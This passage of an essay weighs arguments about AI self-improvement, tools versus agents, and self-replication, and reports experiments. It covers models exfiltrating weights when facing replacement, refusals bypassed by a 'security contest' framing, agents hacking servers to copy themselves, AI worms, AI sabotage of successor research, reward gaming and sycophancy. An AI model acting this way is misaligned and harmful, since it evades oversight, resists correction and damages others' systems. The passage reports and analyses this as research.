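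He argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. A better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. No individual person has ever built an intelligence greater than their own, so he saw no reason to expect a machine slightly cleverer than a person to do it. If anything does, he thought, it will be civilisation as a whole, working over generations.

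Chollet accepted that civilisation improves itself. Science produces better instruments and computers, which scientists use to do more science. Yet he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, even though far more people worked on it. He expected the same of AI, with growing effort producing roughly steady progress.

Chollet's argument is strong against a lone program that thinks its way to superintelligence in a sealed box, but much weaker against an AI company. A current model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, uses software tools, and works among engineers and large stocks of chips. It already has most of the surroundings that Chollet said a mind needs, and the company can improve those too. Surroundings also can't explain everything, since a chimpanzee brought up in a human family doesn't learn algebra. Even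 if civilisation is what improves itself, better AI within it could greatly speed up that improvement. The remaining objection is mostly about speed, and it rests on the record of sciences in which people did all the thinking.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the case about speed more carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that claims of such very fast and long-lasting growth need unusually good evidence, and that their defenders haven't supplied it.

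One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that continuing to double the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades while computers' abilities improved much more slowly. A process with many parts is also limited by the speed of its slowest essential part.

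He then turns to the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the singularity hypothesis by supposing that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A made-up example shows how much depends on this assumption. If each round of improvement makes a system 10% more capable, after 100 rounds it is nearly 14,000 times as capable as at the start. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is only nine-tenths the size of the one before (9%, then 8.1%, and so on), the system never reaches three times its original capability, however many rounds it goes through. Both cases begin with the same 10% gain, so we can't tell which one we are in from seeing an AI improve itself once.

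I. J. Good's followers can answer with the same chip data. At the usual estimate of one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. That puts the returns to research effort, r, at roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. Chips don't do research, so no runaway loop followed, and AI software may have much lower returns than chips did. But if the improved product also does the research, progress can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find. Thorstad is right that defenders need evidence of high returns, but his evidence of falling research productivity doesn't show that returns are low enough to prevent an explosion.

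### Whose "self" is improving?

Another objection is that the term "self-improvement" leaves out the people who choose the goals, pay for the chips and decide which model to release. Richard Socher, who runs Recursive, a startup trying to build self-improving AI, offered this reassurance in December 2026: "we define the rewards, we define the environments" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*). In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun similarly expects scientists to direct AI for a long time, as a supervisor directs PhD students, even where the AI is the better researcher.

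Salvaggio focuses on the narrower problem of how an improvement loop measures progress. Developers have made models much stronger at coding and mathematics by rewarding them for answers that a program can check automatically. No comparable check exists for whether a research question is worth asking. He describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished human papers, then asked the human authors to grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of music.

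This is a good reason to think AI can't yet run the whole loop alone, but it doesn't show that a loop with people in it is safe or slow.

Socher's own example shows that people can define an AI's goal without controlling what happens. If they ask an AI to raise a customer satisfaction score, he said, the quickest method is to have a million bots phone the service line and give top marks. If people then require the ratings to come from real customers, the AI hands out a $1,000 gift certificate for every good rating.

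Socher argues that a company will turn off a system that behaves like this rather than keep paying for it. Lichtenberg notes that this assumes the company can turn it off. It also assumes that the company notices the problem and is itself harmed by it. A firm has a strong reason to stop an AI that wastes its gift certificates, but less reason to stop one that makes money while harming somebody else. Socher also has a stake in the answer, since investors valued his company at $4.65 billion.

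### What does an AI eat for breakfast?

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued in 2023 that AI poses "precisely zero" existential risk unless it has a body that can maintain and copy itself. Living things find energy, repair themselves and reproduce, with abilities that evolved over billions of years. A data centre does none of this and relies on people to supply electricity and replace broken parts. Fix reckoned that a chatbot would last a few seconds without them. Socher similarly argues that factories in which robots build more robots, which some people fear, would still need a supply chain.

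This is mostly right as a description of AI in 2026. No AI system could run a power station, a mine and a chip factory on its own.

But "precisely zero" doesn't follow, as one of Fix's own examples helps to show. He mentions that viruses take over the reproductive machinery of their hosts. A virus has no metabolism of its own, and it still kills people. A rogue program could rely on data centres in much the same way, because their owners would keep them running for other users. Shutting down machines that also run hospitals and banks is a much harder decision than shutting down one known computer.

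An AI that depends on people has a reason not to kill them only if it understands that dependence and plans far enough ahead. A reckless system might wreck the infrastructure it needs and fail a few days later, after the damage was done. Even a system that does plan ahead might wait until robots could do the work people do. So dependence on people makes permanent human extinction less likely in the near future, but it doesn't rule out very large disasters.

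### A 2025 verdict after a year of evidence

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) could still write in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good had described. He said that no system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that every experiment designed to produce it had levelled off after one or two rounds. He concluded that the feedback loop had no empirical support.

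A good part of this still stands. AI still can't build a better successor unaided, and no intelligence explosion has happened.

In 2026, the model that edited its own weights improved over eight sessions in a row, so the claim that every experiment stops after a round or two is out of date. There is also now evidence of a feedback loop, though not of a runaway one. According to Salvaggio, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. The estimate is very uncertain, Anthropic commissioned it, and the company withheld the most useful evidence from the public version.

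Some of El Louadi's evidence was weak even in 2025. He pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But leading models were already close to the maximum score, which left little room for further gains. His graph of smooth progress is even weaker evidence, because he drew the line by putting the growth in training compute into a formula that turns compute into performance. The line would have looked smooth whether or not AI was speeding up its own development.

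The sixty years since Good's paper are also weaker evidence than they seem. Good predicted what would happen once machines were better than people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do any AI research.

By late 2026 the better-informed sceptics had moved to a stronger position, that self-improvement is real but too weak to cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He admits that he could be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also holds that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

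### What the sceptics should expect to see

The sceptics don't agree with one another on everything, but together their arguments imply the following.

| If AI is an ordinary technology | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research, but further gains become harder to get and progress doesn't run away | Rounds of improvement that keep getting shorter or larger without a matching increase in compute |
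| People go on choosing research directions and judging the results | A system that designs and trains a better successor with nobody steering it |
| Accidents do limited damage and become rarer as developers learn | Faults that survive in one generation after another, or harm that nobody can reverse |
| Escaped copies die out once people cut off their hardware and money | Copies that obtain new computers faster than people can remove them |
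| Effects on the economy take decades | Sudden, widespread changes soon after a breakthrough in a lab |

New model releases are a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. But they have also made two predictions about capability that evidence could clearly disprove. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

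## The case that tools can be just as dangerous

Some ordinary technologies can cause extreme disasters, so calling AI an ordinary technology is not reassuring. Whether a machine can copy or improve itself may therefore be the wrong way to tell dangerous machines from safe ones. No single writer makes the whole case, and some of the best arguments for it come from people who are also very worried about self-improving AI.

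### Bombs that governments copied

A nuclear warhead can't copy or improve itself, but people have built more warheads and made them more powerful. The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in 1945, and forty years later governments had about 70,000. The largest ever tested, a Soviet bomb in 1961, was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Each bomb explodes only once, as Joy said, but thousands could explode on the same day.

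A machine doesn't have to copy itself to threaten most of humanity, as nuclear weapons show. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Climate models suggest that smoke from the burning cities could then ruin harvests for years and starve billions more, though such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone.

One launch can also set off others, because each side plans to retaliate. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Governments, not the weapons themselves, would have driven any chain reaction he prevented. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when both governments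 risked nuclear war to gain an advantage. They fear that AI companies and countries will take the same kind of gamble.

But people can count warheads, guard them and take them apart, and they have cut the total to about 12,000. Self-copying software might replace the copies people delete, which warheads can't do.

### One bad file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike makes cybersecurity software that runs on Windows computers in many large organisations. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), CrowdStrike released an update on 18 July 2024 that began disrupting computer systems around the world. Machines that installed the update crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all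 Windows machines. The damage was wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, according to a Microsoft executive's statement to customers reported by Mobile World Live. The outage hit airlines and broadcasters, among others.

CrowdStrike's faulty file had a reproduction number of zero, since no crashed machine passed it to another. It reached millions of computers because the company had built a system for sending updates to all of them quickly. The machines failed together because they shared one flaw, and they would have done so whether it arrived by worm or by official update.

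CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which stopped new machines from receiving it. Repairs took much longer because many computers couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. TechTarget reported that Microsoft posted instructions, assigned hundreds of engineers to help, and worked with CrowdStrike on an automated fix. By 25 July, CrowdStrike counted 97% of its Windows installations as back online.

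CrowdStrike only had to withdraw one file to stop the update, whereas defenders would have had to patch or disconnect computers all over the world to stop a worm. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one machine in a thousand and waited an hour, about 8,500 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. More than 99% of Windows machines still worked, so technicians could look up the repair instructions on other computers.

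The outage is better evidence of how AI might fail than of how much harm the failure would do. A flaw shared by many machines can kill as many people as a nuclear war only if those machines control something capable of killing that many.

### When people do the copying

A chatbot that cannot copy itself can still spread further than any computer worm has, because a company can give a billion people access to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, sometimes to the point of praising harmful decisions. The company withdrew the update within days, but by then the same fault had appeared in conversations all over the world.

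People don't always stop copying something when it turns out to be harmful. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, although doctors warned at the time that lead was poisonous. Companies sold it in nearly every country, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, didn't stop until 2021. The people who profited from it weren't the ones who suffered most, and the harm was slow and hard to see.

A tool can also do harm while serving each user well. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics, gives the example of route-planning apps. An app only gives advice, but so many drivers follow it that the traffic changes. This can trigger Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey slower.

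Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town every morning. They can take a bridge and then a ring road, or a different ring road and then a second bridge. Each ring road always takes 45 minutes, and each bridge takes one minute for every 100 cars. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a bridge and 45 on a ring road, for a total of 65 minutes. Then an app finds a back street that connects the two bridges and takes almost no time. A bridge takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car on it, so taking both bridges is always faster than taking a bridge and a ring road. The app recommends the new route and all 4,000 drivers follow it. Each bridge now takes 40 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before, even though the app gave each driver the best route available.

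Self-replication still adds some danger, because people can decide to stop copying a tool, but a self-replicating system spreads without their consent. This difference matters less when people are slow to stop, as they were with leaded petrol, which they used for 98 years.

### Google Maps and the missing step

The best-known proposal to keep AI as a tool came from Holden Karnofsky in 2012, when he helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In explaining why GiveWell wouldn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an *agent* that acts to achieve goals. He thought it could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it, and the program gains nothing by tricking anyone.

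Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by working out which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that wherever programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. His tool only gives advice, while an aircraft does far more, but people decide what happens in both cases.

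He didn't accept that self-improvement would turn a tool into an agent. He thought people could run an improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. He took the objection that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power over competitors, more seriously. He answered that such a person would be ignoring common sense about safety and wouldn't use a careful theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security to stop reckless people.

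Gwern replied that agents would outcompete tools even if nobody were reckless, because agents are worth more. As AI gets faster, human checking takes up a larger share of the time. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person then spends an hour checking it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. If a later AI does the same work in one minute and the check still takes an hour, removing the person saves 98%. People may also become worse at checking. In chess contests between teams of humans and computers, the humans once added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

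Gwern adds that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it concerns only performance. An agent that can behave like a tool may not do so when people need it to.

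*Tools want to become agents*, an essay on a forum about AI, argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan may be to use the tool itself as an agent, since it is one of the most powerful resources its owner has.

By 2026 companies were clearly building agents, as Gwern had argued they would. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to business sense and customer demand. Karnofsky's two steps still describe today's systems quite well, since the model proposes an action and the harness carries it out. But anyone with access to a capable model can write a harness. If the harness is all that separates a tool from an agent, a rule that allows tools and forbids agents will be very hard to enforce.

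### Improvement with no single self

Drexler, whose assemblers started the fear of grey goo, later proposed an alternative to the self-improving machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. One translates, another designs aircraft parts, and others propose, test and monitor new AI systems. The collection as a whole improves, though no service rewrites itself. For example, a service that writes better training software helps people build a better testing service, which helps them build the next service.

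Drexler thinks this arrangement would be easier to control. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry to do its job perfectly, but its job ends once the text is translated. Developers can test a finished product before release, which they can't do with a machine that keeps changing. Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push armies and traders to hand tactical decisions to AI. He expects much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and people have time to weigh advice.

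Drexler meant this partly as reassurance, but it also makes self-improvement a poor test of danger. Every service in his collection would count as a tool, yet the collection as a whole could improve recursively and quickly. A regulator who checked the services one at a time for self-improvement would find nothing to forbid. Drexler himself says that such services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

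His forecast has been only partly accurate. Companies have built general models that do many jobs, whereas he emphasised a mix of specialised services. They also already sell agents, though nobody has the complete set of superhuman services he expected to come first. His account of improvement has been more accurate, and it fits Anthropic well.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has revived the idea of an AI that only answers questions. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build what he calls a Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Bengio thinks the important distinction is whether a system pursues goals.

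Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace unwanted goals to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people who want things, including to stay alive. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to please them instead of telling the truth. The paper proposes changing both stages. If a web page claims that a drug works, the training data would record only that its author made the claim. Whether the drug works would be a separate, hidden fact whose probability the system has to estimate. This should teach the system to explain why people say things without picking up the habit of saying them itself.

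The predictor would also train on a fixed set of data and never receive a reward for what happens after people act on its predictions. Otherwise it might learn to make its forecasts come true. For example, a prediction that a bank will collapse can cause the panic that makes it collapse. The predictor would also act as a guardrail, estimating how much harm an answer or an agent's action could cause before software allows it. The software would block anything above a set limit.

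The safety argument comes down to a short inequality:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors could make up of all possible predictors that do equally well on the training objective, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a great disaster would require many wrong safety judgements that all fit together. For example, if a harmful plan could succeed only when the guardrail missed 50 separate dangers, and the guardrail had an independent, even chance of missing each one, it would miss all 50 about once in a quadrillion tries.

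That calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but the CrowdStrike machines did not fail independently. One error in the predictor, such as always treating a certain user's activity as a harmless test, could cause all 50 misses at once. Bengio and colleagues don't rely on simple independence, and they include C to allow for accidental patterns that training might strengthen. But they argue that C and R are small without having measured either in a working system, and they give only requirements, not a finished method, for the software that would relabel the data.

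The inequality leaves large gaps because it doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes it makes from too little data, or agents that people build on top of it. Bengio and colleagues had already explained how to turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, and feeding back the result. This is Karnofsky's missing step again. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that the system would end up with the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method for building it falls short in theory and practice.

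Bengio has since moved towards agents himself. He told Rob Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast in April 2026 that the next step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale model would cost billions, and the leading companies aren't waiting. Bengio also said that he now considers a worldwide dictatorship built with AI probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. Such a regime would want AI that follows its orders.

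### Would an AI want a successor?

Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable AI to protect its goals and to make itself more capable. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that these two aims can conflict. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume, and that other dangers deserve more attention.

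**A more capable successor can threaten an AI's goals.** Suppose developers train an AI to make paperclips, but its goal becomes bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and casting becomes its goal. It makes more paperclips, but the first AI's goal was bending, and it now has a stronger rival for the metal. Rewriting its own code carries the same risk. Even an exact copy could be a competitor if the goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend". Bostrom's point that a copy would serve an agent equally well therefore holds only for goals that don't refer to the agent itself.

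**An AI will probably notice in time that improving itself is risky.** Salib considers three abilities that an AI could gain in any order: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and making a successor share its goals. The worst cases for people are those in which an AI can pass on its goals early, because then it has no reason to hold back. But Salib argues that if passing on goals were so easy, people would probably work out how to do it too. He thinks seeing the risk is the easiest of the three, since most people can follow the plot of a *Terminator* film, few can improve the best AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee a successor's goals. An AI would therefore stop at roughly human ability until it could guarantee its successor's goals, and progress would level off, "at least if AIs have their way".

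**AIs could resist together.** Companies that fear an arms race keep building anyway because they can't trust one another. Salib suggests AIs might coordinate better, since there would be only a few of them at first and they could show each other their code or predict the choices of exact copies of themselves. They might even stop people from building a successor by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code.

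The first claim is persuasive for deep changes to a system, but less so for faster chips or better tools, which might not change its goals. Salib accepts that improving hardware is less risky, though he thinks even a large gain in speed could alter an AI's priorities.

Companies now decide whether to build the next model, which is a problem for the other two claims. When Salib wrote the first version in May 2023, AI did very little AI research. By 2026 Bengio was telling Wiblin that the industry was on track to make a "crazy, dangerous bet" by using untrusted AI to design its successors. The open model that edited its own weights did so because researchers gave it the task. If a model were reluctant, its developers could retrain it, use a different one or do the work themselves. The absence of a plateau so far therefore doesn't refute Salib, because AIs haven't controlled whether the next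 model gets built.

A model's reluctance would stop a determined company only if the company couldn't overrule the model. An AI that secretly sabotages its developers' research for years has already escaped their control, even if many people would share its reason. Salib's third claim therefore makes one danger less likely only by assuming that developers have already lost control of their AI.

In a footnote, Salib warns that people might improve AI using narrow AI systems that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement, so his argument is about what an AI would choose for itself and barely covers what a company will do with one. His advice about priorities doesn't depend on whether the AI or the company decides. Even without self-improvement, he writes, AI could deceive people, break into computer systems or help somebody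 make biological weapons, and the harm could be as serious as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

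## Whether AI systems can copy themselves, and whether the copies could be stopped

To spread without people's consent, an AI system would need the ability to set up working copies on other computers, and something would have to make it try. A criminal could tell a model to spread, so even a model with no inclination to copy itself could be dangerous. So far, researchers have found much stronger evidence of the ability than of the inclination.

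### What models do when nobody tells them to spread

Most known attempts by AI models to copy themselves come from situations that researchers designed to provoke them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In 2024, some models that learned their developers would replace them tried to copy their weights to another server. Another team trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were working under pressure.

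The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations from 2023 to 2025, but success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% over that period. Air and colleagues predict that models may become inclined to copy themselves as companies train agents for longer jobs, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off.

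Many models refuse when told to spread. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 77 of 124 requests, often because it judged the access unauthorised. Describing the task as a security contest or a safety evaluation could get around these refusals. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse, so refusals would do little to stop a determined attacker.

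### From an open computer to a locked one

The first widely reported success came from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, that researchers connected to a harness and told to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76% for Meta's model and from 60% to 98% for Alibaba's. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the experiment, also notes that the copies ran on a separate filesystem, which falls far short of spreading across the internet.

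Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan published a larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some with only 14 billion weights. More capable models generally did better. A few copied themselves without explicit instructions, and some coped with missing software or unsuitable hardware.

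But the Fudan models began with access to the computer where the copy would run, so the results show that a model can install itself on a computer, not that it can gain access to one.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues covered more of the problem in RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025. They divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them elsewhere and staying there for a long time. They wrote 86 tasks and tried them on five leading models. They considered none of the models a credible threat yet, although all of them managed some of the parts. According to Air and colleagues, the best result was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, but the scoring was lenient and counted a task as solved if any one of ten attempts worked. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would be expected to score above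 50% on this measure.

RepliBench also scored each task separately, whereas a real replicator has to complete all of them in a row. If four steps each succeed 70% of the time, all four succeed in only 24% of attempts.

Air and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested the steps together. They put an agent on one server and gave it the address of another, which ran a deliberately vulnerable website. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the server, copy over the weights and harness, and start the new copy. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered questions.

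| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Breaking into a server was often easier than producing a working copy. Of the 47 attempts by the larger Qwen model, 30 gained full control of the server but only 9 ended with a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 of its attempts but produced only 6 working copies. Its successor, released three months later, produced 29 in 36 attempts.

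Claude's 81% score is its success rate at copying a different model, Qwen, so by the definition used here Claude did not replicate itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so their models copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. Each resulting copy was a Qwen model, which would then succeed about 19% of the time. Claude's score matters mainly as a forecast of what open-weight models may soon do, or of what could happen if somebody stole the weights of a leading model.

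In one experiment, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each server had a different security flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and then the researchers stopped the experiment. The experiment shows that copies can make further copies, but not how reliably. If each hop had a 33% chance of success, three in a row would work about one time in 27.

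The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The agent also knew which server to attack. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* cites Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who considered such test environments easy to attack. Some real systems are easy targets too, though, and AI agents got into several outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

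In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by not telling the agent where the weaknesses were. They built an imitation company network of 33 machines, a mix of servers, workstations and household-style devices, and released an AI worm into it 15 times for a week each. The worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average. About 44% of break-in attempts worked, and once the worm had control of a machine, it installed itself 88% of the time. When one copy failed to break into a machine, others could try again.

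The worm could also use flaws that were made public only after its model was trained. Guan and colleagues added three machines with such flaws and gave the worm access to the public notices about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Older worms can't use new flaws in this way. A few times, the worm rewrote its own code to get past an obstacle, although nobody had told it to. That is closer to a workaround than to self-improvement, but it made the worm's own records untrustworthy, so the researchers had to check the machines independently.

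The researchers also wrote special tools to help the model install itself, because it made so many mistakes on its own, and the 88% figure depends on those tools. Every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and none had defensive software. Even so, growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, partly because 33 machines leave little room for exponential growth.

### Finding somewhere to run

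An ordinary worm can run on almost any computer with the right flaw, but a capable AI model needs expensive chips. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end data-centre chips. The smaller one needs one chip, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spreading in the real world is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips.

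The files are also large enough to be conspicuous. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, 119 gigabytes takes more than two and a half hours to send. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that this much traffic would look suspicious on a monitored company network. It would stand out at a dentist's office but less so at an AI company, where people move large models every day. Some agents in the experiments also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the previous server, which looks even more ordinary. Watkins, one of the experts Live Science quoted, also said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos couldn't feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much hardware.

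Guan and colleagues found a partial way around the shortage of chips. Only five of their 33 machines counted as having a suitable chip. Copies on the other machines sent their requests to a copy that had one, so the worm could spread to devices far too small to run its model. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the computing power from a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm installed the whole model on a new machine with its own chip in about 69% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues stress that losing any single machine would not stop the whole system. But copies on small devices could do very little if defenders cut off all the machines with chips.

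In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe a test at Anthropic of whether a model could run without any data-centre chips. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion weights among them, since no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, a thousand-token answer, roughly a page and a half of text, would take about 43 minutes.

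People had set that model up by hand. In another test, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 kinds of unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman then released an AI worm into an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

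But GLM-5.2 itself didn't spread. It ran on a separate server and directed the copying of a small model with 8 billion weights (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The copies couldn't have carried on without it. The machines also had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, went further. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026) and pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and told them to spread.

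Kurtzer is right that the tests didn't show a self-replicating AI. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Their warning is based on what they call a rough estimate that small models, if they kept improving at their past rate, would match GLM-5.2 at this task by about the end of 2026.

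Saxton's own experiment shows how limited a very small model can be. He put a model with a billion weights on the cheap computer that controls his lights, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

Anthropic also let a small model leave notes for the next attempt when it failed to install an AI on an unfamiliar device. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to any weights. A worm that passed such notes to its copies would get better at spreading as it spread. Better installation notes don't make a model more intelligent, but they give copies the kind of useful, inheritable variation that Gil's argument from natural selection depends on.

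### How many targets each copy needs

Whether the copies multiply depends on the reproduction number:

R = n × p

Here n is the number of suitable targets a copy tries before somebody removes it, and p is the chance that each attempt produces a working copy. If p is 6%, which Air and colleagues measured on their hardest hop, each copy has to try about 17 suitable targets to replace itself. If p is 33%, it has to try just over three.

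Most of the difficulty is in finding a suitable target, which must be reachable, vulnerable and able to run the model. If one server in 10,000 meets all three conditions, a copy that succeeds in 33% of its attempts on such servers must search about 30,000 servers, on average, to produce one new copy. Software can do this quickly, but defenders can notice the search.

The time before removal matters just as much. Each hop in the three-hop chain took about 54 minutes. Suppose a copy tries one suitable target in each such interval and succeeds 33% of the time. At that rate, it has to survive for about 2 hours and 45 minutes to replace itself. If defenders removed copies after two hours on average, R would be about 0.7 and the outbreak would die out. Most organisations take much longer. Air and colleagues cite a typical detection time of ten days, although defenders might notice a worm sooner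 if it fills a server's most expensive chips.

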